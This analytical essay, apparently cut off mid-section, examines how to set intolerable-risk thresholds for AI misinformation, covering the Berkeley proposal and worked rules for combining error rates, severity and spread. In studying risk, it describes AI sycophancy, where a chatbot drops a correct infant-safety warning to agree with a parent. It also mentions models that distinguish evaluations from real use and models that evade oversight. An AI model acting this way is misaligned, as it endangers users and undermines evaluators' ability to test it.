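# Intolerable-risk thresholds for AI misinformation: combining severity, spread and model competence

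## What an intolerable-risk threshold is, and why misinformation is a difficult case

An intolerable-risk threshold is a stated level of risk at which a company must reduce the risk before building, releasing or using an AI model in a given way. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish such thresholds for their most capable models. The thresholds that followed mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also proposes one for misinformation. It treats a model's false outputs as intolerable when they cause immediate severe harm that rapid spread can worsen.

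Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards. The paper contrasts it with the broader definition in general business standards, where risk means any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and can include good outcomes. Under the safety definition, two AI systems with the same flaw can pose very different risks if one answers questions about medicines and the other suggests names for pets. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a company, sector or society will accept, and a threshold is a written statement of that tolerance.

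### Computing power, capability and risk

The crudest thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, European regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but may still release it. Developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts, so the threshold is a convenient first filter, but it goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

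A capability threshold is set by what a model can do, which serves as a proxy for the risk it poses. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a review by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes an example from OpenAI's policy. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond the help available from 2021 tools. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The definition includes no estimate of how many novices would try to create such a threat or how many people would die.

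A risk threshold supplies those missing quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws its examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator regards a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those two levels, the usual rule is that an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

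Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are more principled than the other two measures, which only approximate the harm society cares about. A dangerous capability may do little damage if malicious people cannot access the model or if defences hold. A company that asks only whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and not how likely that is, can therefore set its threshold too strictly. Risk thresholds also let companies measure different dangers in the same units. Without them, a company might unknowingly accept far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from pathogens. Fixing the number beforehand also makes it harder for executives to look at the results and then decide that whatever risk they found is acceptable.

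The risk is hard to estimate. There are few past AI disasters to count, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easier. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is too much. The annual likelihood that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

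Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. A company first states the level of risk it will not exceed. It then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes its capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to go ahead. The risk threshold is only one input to the decision, at least until the estimates improve. Raman and colleagues agree that capability is an imperfect proxy, and warn that choosing a capability threshold still implies a choice about how much risk to tolerate. Where no single measure is good enough, they would use several together and accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

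### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

The companies' text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's copy, is voluntary but fairly specific. The signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and check how close their models were to doing so. They committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. They could base a threshold on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the context of deployment, provided that someone could tell whether a model had breached it.

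A day later, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union made a softer promise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds of severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The factors they listed for consideration included a system's reach and its deployment context, both of which matter a great deal for misinformation. Their two examples were help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight.

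Companies have followed the examples more than the list. METR counted twelve safety policies published by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds, and its summary of those policies does not include unintentional misinformation among the dangers. Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation and NVIDIA tracks persuasion, which are related but different problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says the scope is narrow because its members manage a broad spectrum of risks through other policies and reserve these frameworks for risks that conventional methods may not handle. That is a fair argument for treating misinformation as an ordinary product-safety matter. Raman and colleagues reply that focusing on the misuse of advanced, sometimes futuristic capabilities draws attention away from harms caused by the limitations of models already in use.

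### Misinformation, disinformation and honest mistakes

Misinformation is false or misleading information that someone produces or passes on without intending to deceive, while disinformation is produced deliberately to deceive. The same claim can be both at different times, as when a propagandist invents it and a worried parent repeats it in good faith. When the claim comes from an AI model, the distinction depends on what the people involved are trying to do. A fraudster who has a model write fake medical advice is producing disinformation. A chatbot that gives the same advice to someone who honestly asked for help is producing misinformation, and in that case there is no attacker to block.

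Raman and colleagues restrict their threshold to this unintentional kind of misinformation and name three ways a model produces it. Suppose a parent is using a chatbot to help look after a six-month-old baby with a cough.

Hallucination is fluent output that is false, nonsensical or unsupported. For example, the parent asks for the right dose of a medicine and gets a wrong figure, stated confidently. An output can conflict with the user's input, the surrounding context or the facts, and conflict with the facts matters most here. Noisy or insufficient training data is a frequent cause. Some researchers argue that hallucination is unavoidable, since no training process can capture every truth about the world. One early mistake can also produce others, because the model builds the rest of its answer on it. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4 could identify 87% of its own mistakes when asked about them,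 and an earlier version of ChatGPT could identify 67%. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows that a model can output an error it is able to recognise.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's point of view, whether or not that view is correct. For example, a parent might suggest honey for a baby's cough, and the chatbot rightly warns that honey can cause botulism in babies under one. When the parent replies that the whole family grew up on it, the chatbot drops the warning and reassures them. Developers cannot simply train this tendency away, because customers often want an assistant that adapts to its user.

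The third route is the failure to correct a false premise. Suppose the parent instead asks how many spoonfuls of honey to give, assuming that honey is safe. A model that replies "half a teaspoon" leaves that mistake uncorrected. Raman and colleagues call such errors "adversarial facts", although users often supply them innocently. The only measurement they cite is now dated. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3 agreed with incorrect statements 4.8% to 26% of the time.

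These distinctions matter for measuring the problem. A quiz of plain factual questions can catch hallucinations, but it contains no opinion for the model to flatter and no buried error for it to correct, so a model could do well on the quiz and still fail the parent in both of those ways. Raman and her co-authors would combine the three into a score for how uncertain each output is, and they think separate thresholds are unnecessary. The score helps only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

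### Why a weapons threshold is a poor template

For weapons, the same Berkeley researchers could propose a nearly numerical threshold. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Evaluators can investigate this by giving one group the model and the internet, giving another group only the internet, and having experts grade both groups' plans.

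Misinformation has no equivalent skill to isolate, because it comes from the general ability to write a plausible answer on any subject. That ability also makes the product useful, and a rule that halted development wherever it appeared would halt all development. Raman and colleagues accept that a misinformation threshold may call for limits on particular uses, or for added safeguards, where a weapons threshold would stop the model altogether. Capability is also a much weaker proxy for risk with misinformation than with weapons, where more capability generally means more danger. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but as outputs grow more sophisticated, ordinary users and even linguists find it harder to tell false ones from true ones, so the net effect on risk is unclear.

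Misinformation risks also tend to appear late. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks from the research literature, places more than 80% of its misinformation risks after deployment. That percentage counts descriptions of risks, not injuries, so it shows only when researchers expect harm. Their expectation is reasonable, because a developer can test before release how often a model is wrong about infant medicine but cannot fully observe who will ask, whether they will check the answer, or whom they will tell.

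Risk also depends on where the model is used. A model that makes things up poses little risk when it helps a novelist, but the same model with the same error rate could do serious damage if people relied on it for legal work, or if it ran inside a social media platform that spread its errors to large numbers of people. A single threshold for the model cannot distinguish these cases. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems (2025)*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, supports the general point that thresholds can be based on deployment context, and that not all of them should be about the model.

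Finally, many small harms may add up. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds for AI developers are especially warranted where a single event causes large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible. Misinformation often meets neither condition. In a hypothetical case where one health answer in ten million led to a serious injury, a service that gave a hundred million such answers a day would cause ten serious injuries daily. No single injury would look like a catastrophe, and in many cases a hospital or an app developer might stand between the model and the patient.

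To count such harms, whoever sets the threshold has to decide which ones to include. Koessler and her co-authors suggest starting with a legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. They add that a threshold might cover only direct effects. That rule would include the parent who followed bad advice but could leave out the neighbour who heard it second-hand, which is a problem because misinformation does more harm as it spreads. People also received bad advice before chatbots existed, so the relevant quantity is usually the absolute increase in harm. A percentage increase can mislead, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

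The total risk a regulator accepts also depends on how finely it divides the risks. US rocket launches once had three separate limits, each of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later merged them into a single limit of about 100 in a million. If medicine, law and finance each get their own misinformation threshold, each has to be stricter than one threshold for all three would be. Otherwise, the total risk that society accepts will grow with every new category.

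The risks from weapons and misinformation are also hard to estimate for different reasons. There are hardly any events from which to estimate the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, while false answers are plentiful but it is hard to show that a particular answer caused a particular injury. Raman and colleagues waver on the present impact of AI misinformation, describing it as severe but "(arguably)" not yet intolerable, and later reporting a common view among experts that the models' persuasive effects are already unacceptable. They suspect that years of social media have raised society's tolerance for falsehood. If so, a threshold based on what people now tolerate would allow a level of falsehood that earlier generations might have refused.

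## The Berkeley proposal: immediate severe harm made worse by spread

The misinformation case study was a late addition to the Berkeley paper. In November 2024, after a roundtable on the Berkeley campus, the researchers released a working paper that covered only capability-based misuse, meaning the harm malicious people could do with a model's dangerous abilities. After a virtual workshop in December and further comments by email, Raman and colleagues expanded the 2025 version to include harmful uses, social impacts and the models' limitations. They also added three case studies, on weapons, models that deceive their evaluators, and misinformation.

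The workshops and the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI had drawn their attention to a different kind of danger. They now thought the most likely source of insidious harm was the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical fields. Their examples are unchecked automation of jobs and large-scale discrimination by algorithms, neither of which requires an attacker. The new definition of intolerable risk therefore covers system failures, the unintended results of a chain of events, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

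The proposal puts misinformation under "persuasion and manipulation", with fraud and propaganda, rather than in its own category. The evidence listed there is about deliberate persuasion, such as political messages tailored to the recipient. None of it covers the case study's situation, in which an honest user receives a wrong answer.

### The wording and the vaccine example

Under the proposal, misinformation in a model's outputs presents an intolerable risk when it causes "immediate severe harms that can be further exacerbated by accelerated spread". The proposal's only example is misinformation about vaccines during a pandemic. Someone who believes a false claim and refuses a vaccine may fall ill and infect other people. If the pandemic lasts longer as a result, economic losses and pressure on scarce resources follow.

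In this example, both the claim and the virus spread, so a man who never repeats the claim can still infect his family. Most false medical answers do not cause contagious harm. A wrong dose of a painkiller, for example, harms only the person who takes it. The example therefore suits the proposal unusually well, but the wording of the threshold does not settle the common case of an error that reaches many people who do not pass it on. A chatbot might, for instance, give the same wrong dose to ten thousand parents, none of whom repeats it. Raman and colleagues would probably count this error, because they suggest a platform's number of active users as one sign of potential spread.

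The example also fits badly with the word "immediate", because a person who refuses a vaccine may fall ill months later or not at all. The word makes more sense if it means "direct", which would distinguish the harm to the believer from the later harm to everyone else. The proposal does not define "immediate" or "severe".

The wording for misinformation is also slightly less firm. A model that crosses the weapons or deception threshold "should be regarded" as an intolerable risk, while one that crosses the misinformation threshold "can be regarded" as one. The difference may be accidental, but it matches the authors' view that misinformation does not always call for a halt to development.

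### The ingredients

To apply the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend "an ensemble of model competence scores and risk estimates", which a company or regulator would compare with the potential spread. This would produce a separate risk tolerance for each application or field.

They discuss the uncertainty score for each output at greater length than any other measure, but they do not define a competence score. The uncertainty score has to be calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers to which a model assigns 90% confidence should be correct. A hospital could then send every answer below a chosen confidence level to a pharmacist. Calibration alone does not make a model competent. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but too unreliable for choosing a dose.

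The authors warn that training that reduces hallucination can also make calibration worse, and that scores can fail when users' questions differ from the training data. For example, a model trained mainly on adult medicine might be confidently wrong about infants. They want developers to disclose enough about the training data that companies building on a model can adjust the scores. Where reliable scores are impossible, they suggest explicit warnings or using several models together. They have limited faith in warnings, because a model that keeps admitting its limits can seem humble and so encourage people to rely on it too much.

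Competence covers only the generation of misinformation. Developers can estimate how often a model produces false statements by checking its facts and testing its memory and reasoning. The authors consider it far harder to estimate the probability that a false statement then does damage, because that depends on whether anyone believes the statement, acts on it, or catches the mistake in time.

The risk also depends on society's defences. Raman and colleagues suspect that misinformation would already count as intolerable if judged only by what models can do and the possible consequences. They credit journalists, fact-checkers and activists with limiting the damage, though not enough. On that view, the risk from an unchanged model could rise if a newspaper closed its fact-checking desk. A company that estimated the risk only once, before release, would miss the increase.

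Severity depends on the context of use. All else being equal, irreversible harm, such as a destroyed kidney, counts as worse than harm that can usually be put right, such as an overpaid tax bill. To indicate scale, the proposal cites a 2023 experiment by Pan and co-authors on automated systems that answer factual questions on any subject. Deliberate misinformation from language models reduced the systems' performance by up to 87%, and unintentional misinformation reduced it by 5% to 15%. This is good evidence that false text can contaminate the information other software relies on, but weak evidence about severity, because nobody in the experiment came to harm and a 15% fall in performance can't be converted into injuries. The proposal acknowledges that the results may be specific to such systems, but predicts harm on a similar scale in related settings.

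For spread, they recommend looking at both how far and how fast misinformation travels. They mention the Breakout Scale, which ranks covert influence operations on six levels, and suggest that developers monitor how people use a model through its programming interface. Developers can then see how many people received an answer, but not what happened after someone copied it into a group chat. The authors are more worried about cases where one company owns both the model and the social platform that carries its outputs. They want automated content checks there, with third-party oversight.

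### House plants, hospitals and the bar on sensitive uses

Raman and colleagues want error tolerances to vary by field, with strict ones for uses such as medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing, because the same error rate does more harm in some fields than in others. They compare advice on house plants, where a wrong watering schedule kills a fern, with advice on health, where a wrong dose can kill a patient. They cite reliability standards for medical devices as a precedent.

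Their firmest practical recommendation is that regulators bar a model from sensitive applications if an evaluation finds both high uncertainty and high estimated risk, unless the benefits justify the risk. The same model could still be used for other purposes, such as gardening advice. The authors also want sensitive applications to include a person with the power to make the decision, however certain the model's outputs are.

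"Uncertainty" could mean two things here. In the discussion of competence, it is the model's uncertainty about an answer. In an earlier passage on limiting the purposes for which companies may use a model, it is the evaluators' uncertainty about the risk. A model might often be uncertain even though evaluators know precisely how often it fails, or it might be very confident in a hospital where nobody has tested it. Both kinds of uncertainty are reasons for caution, but the model's calls for a better model, or one that declines to answer more often, while the evaluators' calls for more testing. The earlier passage would let regulators bar a use because the risk estimate is too uncertain, even before the risk reaches a "critical" level, which the proposal sets below the intolerable one.

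Fields are also hard to keep apart in a general-purpose chatbot. A question about a house plant becomes a medical question if the user's toddler has just eaten a leaf. Raman and colleagues are aware of the problem, since they object to wrong health advice in Google's AI-generated search summaries. A bar on medical applications would not cover those summaries, because a search engine is not a medical product. A bar on answering medical questions would cover them, but the company would need a reliable way to recognise such questions, and people would lose the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

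Assigning responsibility is also difficult. The authors address their thresholds mainly to model developers and regulators, not to the companies that build products on those models. But the misinformation threshold depends on the product, and a developer may not know that a customer has put its model into a triage service. As a partial solution, the authors propose that developers should share information about training data, while regulators decide which uses to forbid.

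### What an evaluator would still need

Raman and colleagues sensibly propose that any risk threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), the same five researchers say such thresholds are meant to define "a measurable point" at which dangerous scenarios become possible. The misinformation threshold does not yet meet this standard.

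Suppose 200 people delayed seeing a doctor because of a chatbot's advice, and three of them spent a week in hospital and recovered. One evaluator might call that harm severe because of the hospital stays, and another might disagree because all three recovered. The text provides no way to settle the disagreement.

They would have the same trouble with the "ensemble", which has no formula. They could average the scores, multiply them, or reject any product that fails on a single score, and their choice could determine whether a product passes. They might also count spread twice, because the authors treat reach as part of the likelihood of impact, which belongs in the risk estimate, and then recommend judging that estimate against potential spread.

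The paper also gives a sample numerical threshold for misinformation, which describes a significant increase in its spread, with reach up by "x%" and engagement above "y%". Both percentages are still placeholders. The sample refers to use by "threat actors", who would normally be spreading disinformation, so it does not fit the honest mistakes in the case study. It also leaves out severity. A harmless rumour about a film star could cross the threshold, while dangerous advice given in thousands of private chats might fall below it because it produced no public engagement.

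Newman and colleagues have a fair reply to much of this. They present the paper as a template and state that it does not draw explicit red lines or recommend standard scales of severity. They also doubt that one set of numbers would suit everyone, since damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They think governments, outside experts and the communities at risk should help choose the tolerances, rather than leaving the choice to companies alone. They prefer a "good, not perfect" threshold to none, and they promise more detail in later work.

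This justifies leaving the final numbers to others. The case study offers illustrative numbers for healthcare, but it borrows them from medical devices, such as 95% reliability with 95% confidence, and does not show how severity or spread would change them. The other two case studies come closer to a usable test. The weapons case study uses the 25-percentage-point figure, and the deception case study sets a provisional limit, which a model crosses if it correctly distinguishes tests from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. The authors have low confidence in the 60% figure and advise regulators to rely mainly on the wording. They could have set a similar provisional limit for misinformation in one narrow use, such as questions about medicine for infants, and shown how an evaluator would get from test results to a decision.

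The word "immediate" also fits poorly with the scope of the case study, which Raman and colleagues define as both false information and the pollution of the information ecosystem, in which people lose a shared sense of what is true. They fear that misinformation will erode trust in the media and weaken democracies, and they introduce it as a risk whose harms compound. Loss of trust takes years, so if "immediate" means "soon", the threshold excludes half of the declared scope. Reading it as "direct" helps only a little, because no single answer from a model causes that loss.

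They could reply that each threshold addresses only some of the risks in its category, as they state before listing the thresholds. Slow damage to trust would then need its own threshold, perhaps based on the surveys of trust in media that they suggest as a measure. That reply is consistent, but they do not propose such a threshold. The case study therefore has no threshold for the slow accumulation of harm, the danger that did most to widen the paper's scope.

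Read literally, the threshold also takes effect too late. It refers to outputs "causing" harm, which nobody can observe until someone has been hurt. The authors insist on preventing intolerable harm before it happens. Their risk estimates are meant to predict harm, and they advise setting warning levels several steps below the intolerable one. But without a scale of severity, an evaluator cannot tell where those steps are.

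Raman and colleagues write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify a failure to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. Yet they would ban sensitive uses only where "the risk-benefit tradeoff cannot be justified". In the passage on absolute risks, they also ask regulators to weigh benefits as a model approaches the intolerable level, which partly reconciles the two positions. The ban would then be a precaution below the threshold. But they also expect a misinformation threshold to trigger responses that include limits on particular uses and required mitigation, so it is unclear whether the ban comes before the threshold or follows from it.

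### What the MIT percentages count

Raman and colleagues support their account of the problem with figures from the MIT AI Risk Repository. These figures count published descriptions of risks, but the authors' wording makes them sound like statistics about real incidents. They write of risks "being recorded in the post-deployment phase" and say humans are responsible for 36% of the "cases" of pollution of the information ecosystem.

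Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched for documents that classify AI risks and copied out each risk as its authors had presented it. They then coded each entry for who or what causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and when the risk arises. They did not record how likely or severe any risk was. The figure of 89% for AI as the cause of false information therefore means that the original authors attributed the risk to an AI system in 89% of the relevant entries.

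The figures have also changed since the Berkeley paper. The version of the repository from March 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

| Share of entries | Raman and colleagues, 2025 | Repository, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information: AI as cause | 89% | 87% |
| False or misleading information: unintentional | 74% | 58% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem: AI as cause | 50% | 36% |
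| Pollution of the information ecosystem: humans as cause | 36% | 23% |
| Misinformation risks arising after deployment | over 80% | 75% (false information), 77% (pollution) |

The fall from 74% to 58% does not show that models have begun to mislead people on purpose. The database grew, and the newer descriptions may be less clear about intent. Misinformation accounts for fewer than a hundred entries, about 5% of the total, so a few new documents can shift the percentages. Some entries are near-duplicates because several documents share a lead author. Slattery and colleagues also left out documents that cover only one category of risk, which excludes the specialist literature on misinformation.

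One change that does bear on the proposal is that 41% of the entries on pollution of the information ecosystem, the largest group, are now coded as having neither AI nor humans as the clear cause. The researchers use this code when a risk arises from the interaction of people and AI systems, or when the description leaves the cause unclear. Interaction is the expected cause if the damage depends on people passing false claims along.

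The claim that misinformation harms appear after release stands without the repository's percentages, which only corroborate it. Raman and colleagues could also answer that they use the repository mainly to define their subject. But an evaluator who needs a probability of harm for a risk estimate cannot get one from the repository.

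## Rules for combining competence, severity and spread

Engineers have long combined error rates with consequences. Their standard method is probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break an accident into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each link, and calculate how often the whole chain will occur and how much damage it will do. Raman and colleagues mention a 2025 workbook by Wisakanto and co-authors that adapts this method to AI and produces a report card of risk levels. They also cite a simpler precedent from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which assesses a medical device's safety by considering how likely the device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed to it. Raman and colleagues expect regulators to adopt methods like these, but are not yet confident enough to recommend any one of them on its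 own.

The FDA's quantities correspond closely to the severe-error rate, the chance that someone acts on a dangerous answer, and reach. They include no counterpart to onward spread, because a fault in one patient's pacemaker does not cause a fault in another's. An evaluator could multiply all four quantities, ignore spread until the harm is severe enough, limit the probability of a disaster, or link the quantities in a network of probabilities. The Berkeley proposal does not specify which method to use, so the worked rules and limits that follow are illustrations with no official standing.

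### Multiplying the ingredients

If a health assistant gives ten million answers a week and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, 1,000 people a week receive a dangerous answer. If one in 20 of them acts on it and is harmed, that is 50 people harmed each week.

Now suppose that each person who receives the false claim passes it to r others on average, and that those others act on it and repeat it just as readily. If r is 0.5, the first 1,000 people tell 500, who tell 250, who tell 125, and the total approaches 2,000. In general, the series 1 + r + r² + … adds up to 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. The expected number of people harmed by a week's answers is therefore:

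answers × severe-error rate × share of people who act × 1/(1 − r)

If a regulator limited the harm to 20 people a week, the highest acceptable error rate would depend heavily on r.

| Others told per person (r) | Multiplier | People harmed at 1 error in 10,000 | Highest error rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 500 | 1 in 250,000 |
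| 1 or more | no finite total | no finite total | none |

When r is 1, each group of listeners creates another group of the same size, so the formula gives an infinite total. The formula no longer works at that point, because real rumours end when people lose interest, hear a correction or run out of people to tell. A cautious regulator would withhold approval until someone had a better model of the spread. The formula is also very sensitive to r just below 1. If r rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the number of people harmed doubles from 500 to 1,000, and no test of the AI model can show which value is right, because r depends on what people do with its answers.

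The formula also leaves out speed, although Raman and colleagues want evaluators to consider it. Speed determines how much harm a correction can prevent. If r is 0.9 and a correction stops the claim after two rounds of retelling, about 135 people are harmed instead of 500. A company could stop the claim in time if two rounds took a month, but probably not if they took an hour.

Under the product rule, a company can meet the limit through better safeguards as well as better accuracy. With r at 0.5, the company could meet it without improving the model if a prompt to ring a pharmacist cut the share of people who act on dangerous answers from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. This flexibility is useful, but a company could also pass by assuming that its users are very careful, which outsiders can't check as easily as an error rate.

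A plant-care assistant with the same traffic and error rate would also give 1,000 badly wrong answers a week, and 50 people would lose a plant. At $10 a plant, they would lose $500 in total, or $5,000 if r is 0.9. No plausible amount of spread would make this harm comparable to 50 poisoned children.

### What expected harm hides

Two assistants can have the same expected harm but pose very different dangers. The health assistant, before any onward spread, harms 50 people a week, or 2,600 a year. A second assistant might harm nobody in most years but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of harming 2.6 million people. Its expected harm is also 2,600 people a year, but hospitals that could cope with 50 people a week would be overwhelmed by 2.6 million in one year.

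The second case is more plausible for AI than for most products, because copies of a model share their flaws. A thousand dangerous answers in a week could be unrelated errors, or a faulty update could have led the model to give a thousand parents the same wrong dose.

Regulators in older industries often deal with this by setting several limits. Koessler and colleagues explain that a risk threshold can be a single expected value or a set of paired likelihoods and severities. They add that the paired form seems much more common in regulation, at least for deaths. An F/N diagram shows a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and how often accidents kill at least that many people on the vertical axis. The limit slopes downwards, so larger accidents have to be rarer.

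A misinformation version might allow a 1 in 100 chance per year that a single false claim severely harms more than 1,000 people, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that one harms more than 100,000. The second assistant would fail, since its chance of a far larger disaster is 1 in 1,000. The first would pass if its 2,600 injuries came from many unrelated errors, even though it hurts people every week. A limit on disasters therefore works best alongside a limit on expected harm. The disaster limit is much harder to enforce, because nobody can observe a 1 in 10,000 annual chance, so it has to be estimated from a model of how claims spread.

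The product rule can also allow a high risk to each user when a tool has few users. Suppose a tool for a rare disease has 500 users and harms one in 50 of them each week. That is ten people, which is within the limit of 20, but few patients would knowingly accept those odds. The British nuclear limit avoids this problem because it applies to the risk faced by an individual member of the public. Some rules also protect particular groups. Koessler and her co-authors note that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A misinformation rule could similarly set stricter limits for questions about infants.

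### Putting severity first

The product rule also requires every harm to be measured in the same units. If a dead fern counts as any harm at all, enough dead ferns outweigh a dead person. A gate avoids this by ignoring spread for harms below a set severity. For example, a regulator might count only deaths, permanent injuries and hospital stays. The plant-care assistant would then score zero for its dead ferns, however many people repeated the advice.

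This is the most natural reading of the Berkeley wording, in which severe harm comes first and spread can make it worse. But the gate has to apply to individual answers rather than whole products, because even a plant-care assistant will occasionally be asked about poisoning.

A gate's main fault is that harms just below its severity threshold count for nothing, however many people they affect. A false claim about food storage could give a million people a week of vomiting and still not count if none went to hospital. A regulator could add a lower gate for harms that affect very large numbers of people, such as a week's illness in more than 10,000. With enough gates, the rule starts to resemble a product with a weight for each level of severity.

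Multiplying severity levels by likelihood scores can distort the result. Raman and colleagues discuss a harm scale by Hoffman and Frase that is generally logarithmic, meaning that each level represents a multiple of the harm at the level below. If each step means ten times more harm, a level 5 event is 10,000 times worse than a level 1 event. But if an evaluator multiplies the level numbers by likelihood scores from 1 to 5, a very unlikely catastrophe gets the same score as a very likely nuisance. The evaluator has to multiply the harms and probabilities themselves.

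The three rules work better together than separately. A gate can filter out harms that don't count, a cap on the product can limit recurring harm, and a separate limit can cover disasters.

### Linking the probabilities in a network

All the calculations so far treat the factors as independent, which they rarely are. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for modelling the dependencies between them. Five of the paper's six authors also wrote the Berkeley proposal.

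A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as the tone of an answer, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. Each node has a set of possible states and a table that gives the probability of each state for every combination of states in the nodes that point to it. When new evidence changes one part of the network, an algorithm recalculates the probabilities in the rest.

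In the health assistant's case, suppose that 400 of the 1,000 dangerous answers sound confident and 600 sound hesitant. People act on 11% of the confident answers and 1% of the hesitant ones, so 44 and 6 people come to harm, for a total of 50 as before. If the developer then retrains the model and every answer sounds confident, 110 people come to harm, even though the error rate has not changed. A product that still assumed that 1 person in 20 acts on a dangerous answer would still give 50. The network can also be used to reason from effects to causes. Before the retraining, 44 of the 50 injuries followed confident answers, which suggests that tone is a good first target for reducing harm.

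Jackson and her co-authors want the last node in the network to show whether the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Their example network is only illustrative. It covers phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, and links variables such as an AI model's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

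Where data is scarce, they suggest using expert opinion and weighting each estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 5% of people act on dangerous advice, and that estimate is weighted as 100 observations. A study of 900 people then finds that 10% do. The combined figure is 9.5%, close to the study's result because the study has nine times the weight. In the simple health example, that change alone would raise the estimated number of people harmed from 50 to 95.

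This kind of Bayesian network would transfer to misinformation fairly easily. Nodes for the user's trust in the assistant and ability to check its answers would replace the nodes for attackers. An evaluator could vary one probability at a time to see which most affects the result. Onward spread is harder to model, because arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but a rumour can return to people who have already passed it on. The evaluator would have to add a new set of nodes for each round of retelling or calculate the spread multiplier separately.

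The cybersecurity data would not transfer to misinformation. Jackson and colleagues consider cybersecurity particularly suitable because the field has invested heavily in collecting evidence about incidents, and even there they find little or no data on some AI-enabled attacks. Researchers can also count how many people click on a phishing link, while injuries from wrong answers are much harder to trace. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for traditional phishing.

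The paper acknowledges other limits. Simple networks leave out partial successes, someone has to keep the structure up to date, and industry reports may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it. The paper calls for future research to check networks in several ways, including whether they predict new incidents. It also found no standard method for turning test results, such as a model's 80% score on a medical exam, into probabilities, such as the chance that a parent will receive a dangerous dose. This may be the most serious obstacle to applying the method to misinformation.

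Someone would still have to choose the limit that defines the last node, a choice that Jackson and colleagues call "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

### Comparing the upper end with the limit

Estimates of harm come with a range, and whether an assistant passes can depend on which point in that range evaluators compare with the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 people harmed a week and r is 0.5, and evaluators find one dangerous answer in a sample of 100,000. Their best estimate is ten people harmed a week, so the assistant passes. But one error is so little evidence that, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be nearly five times as high, or about 47 people a week.

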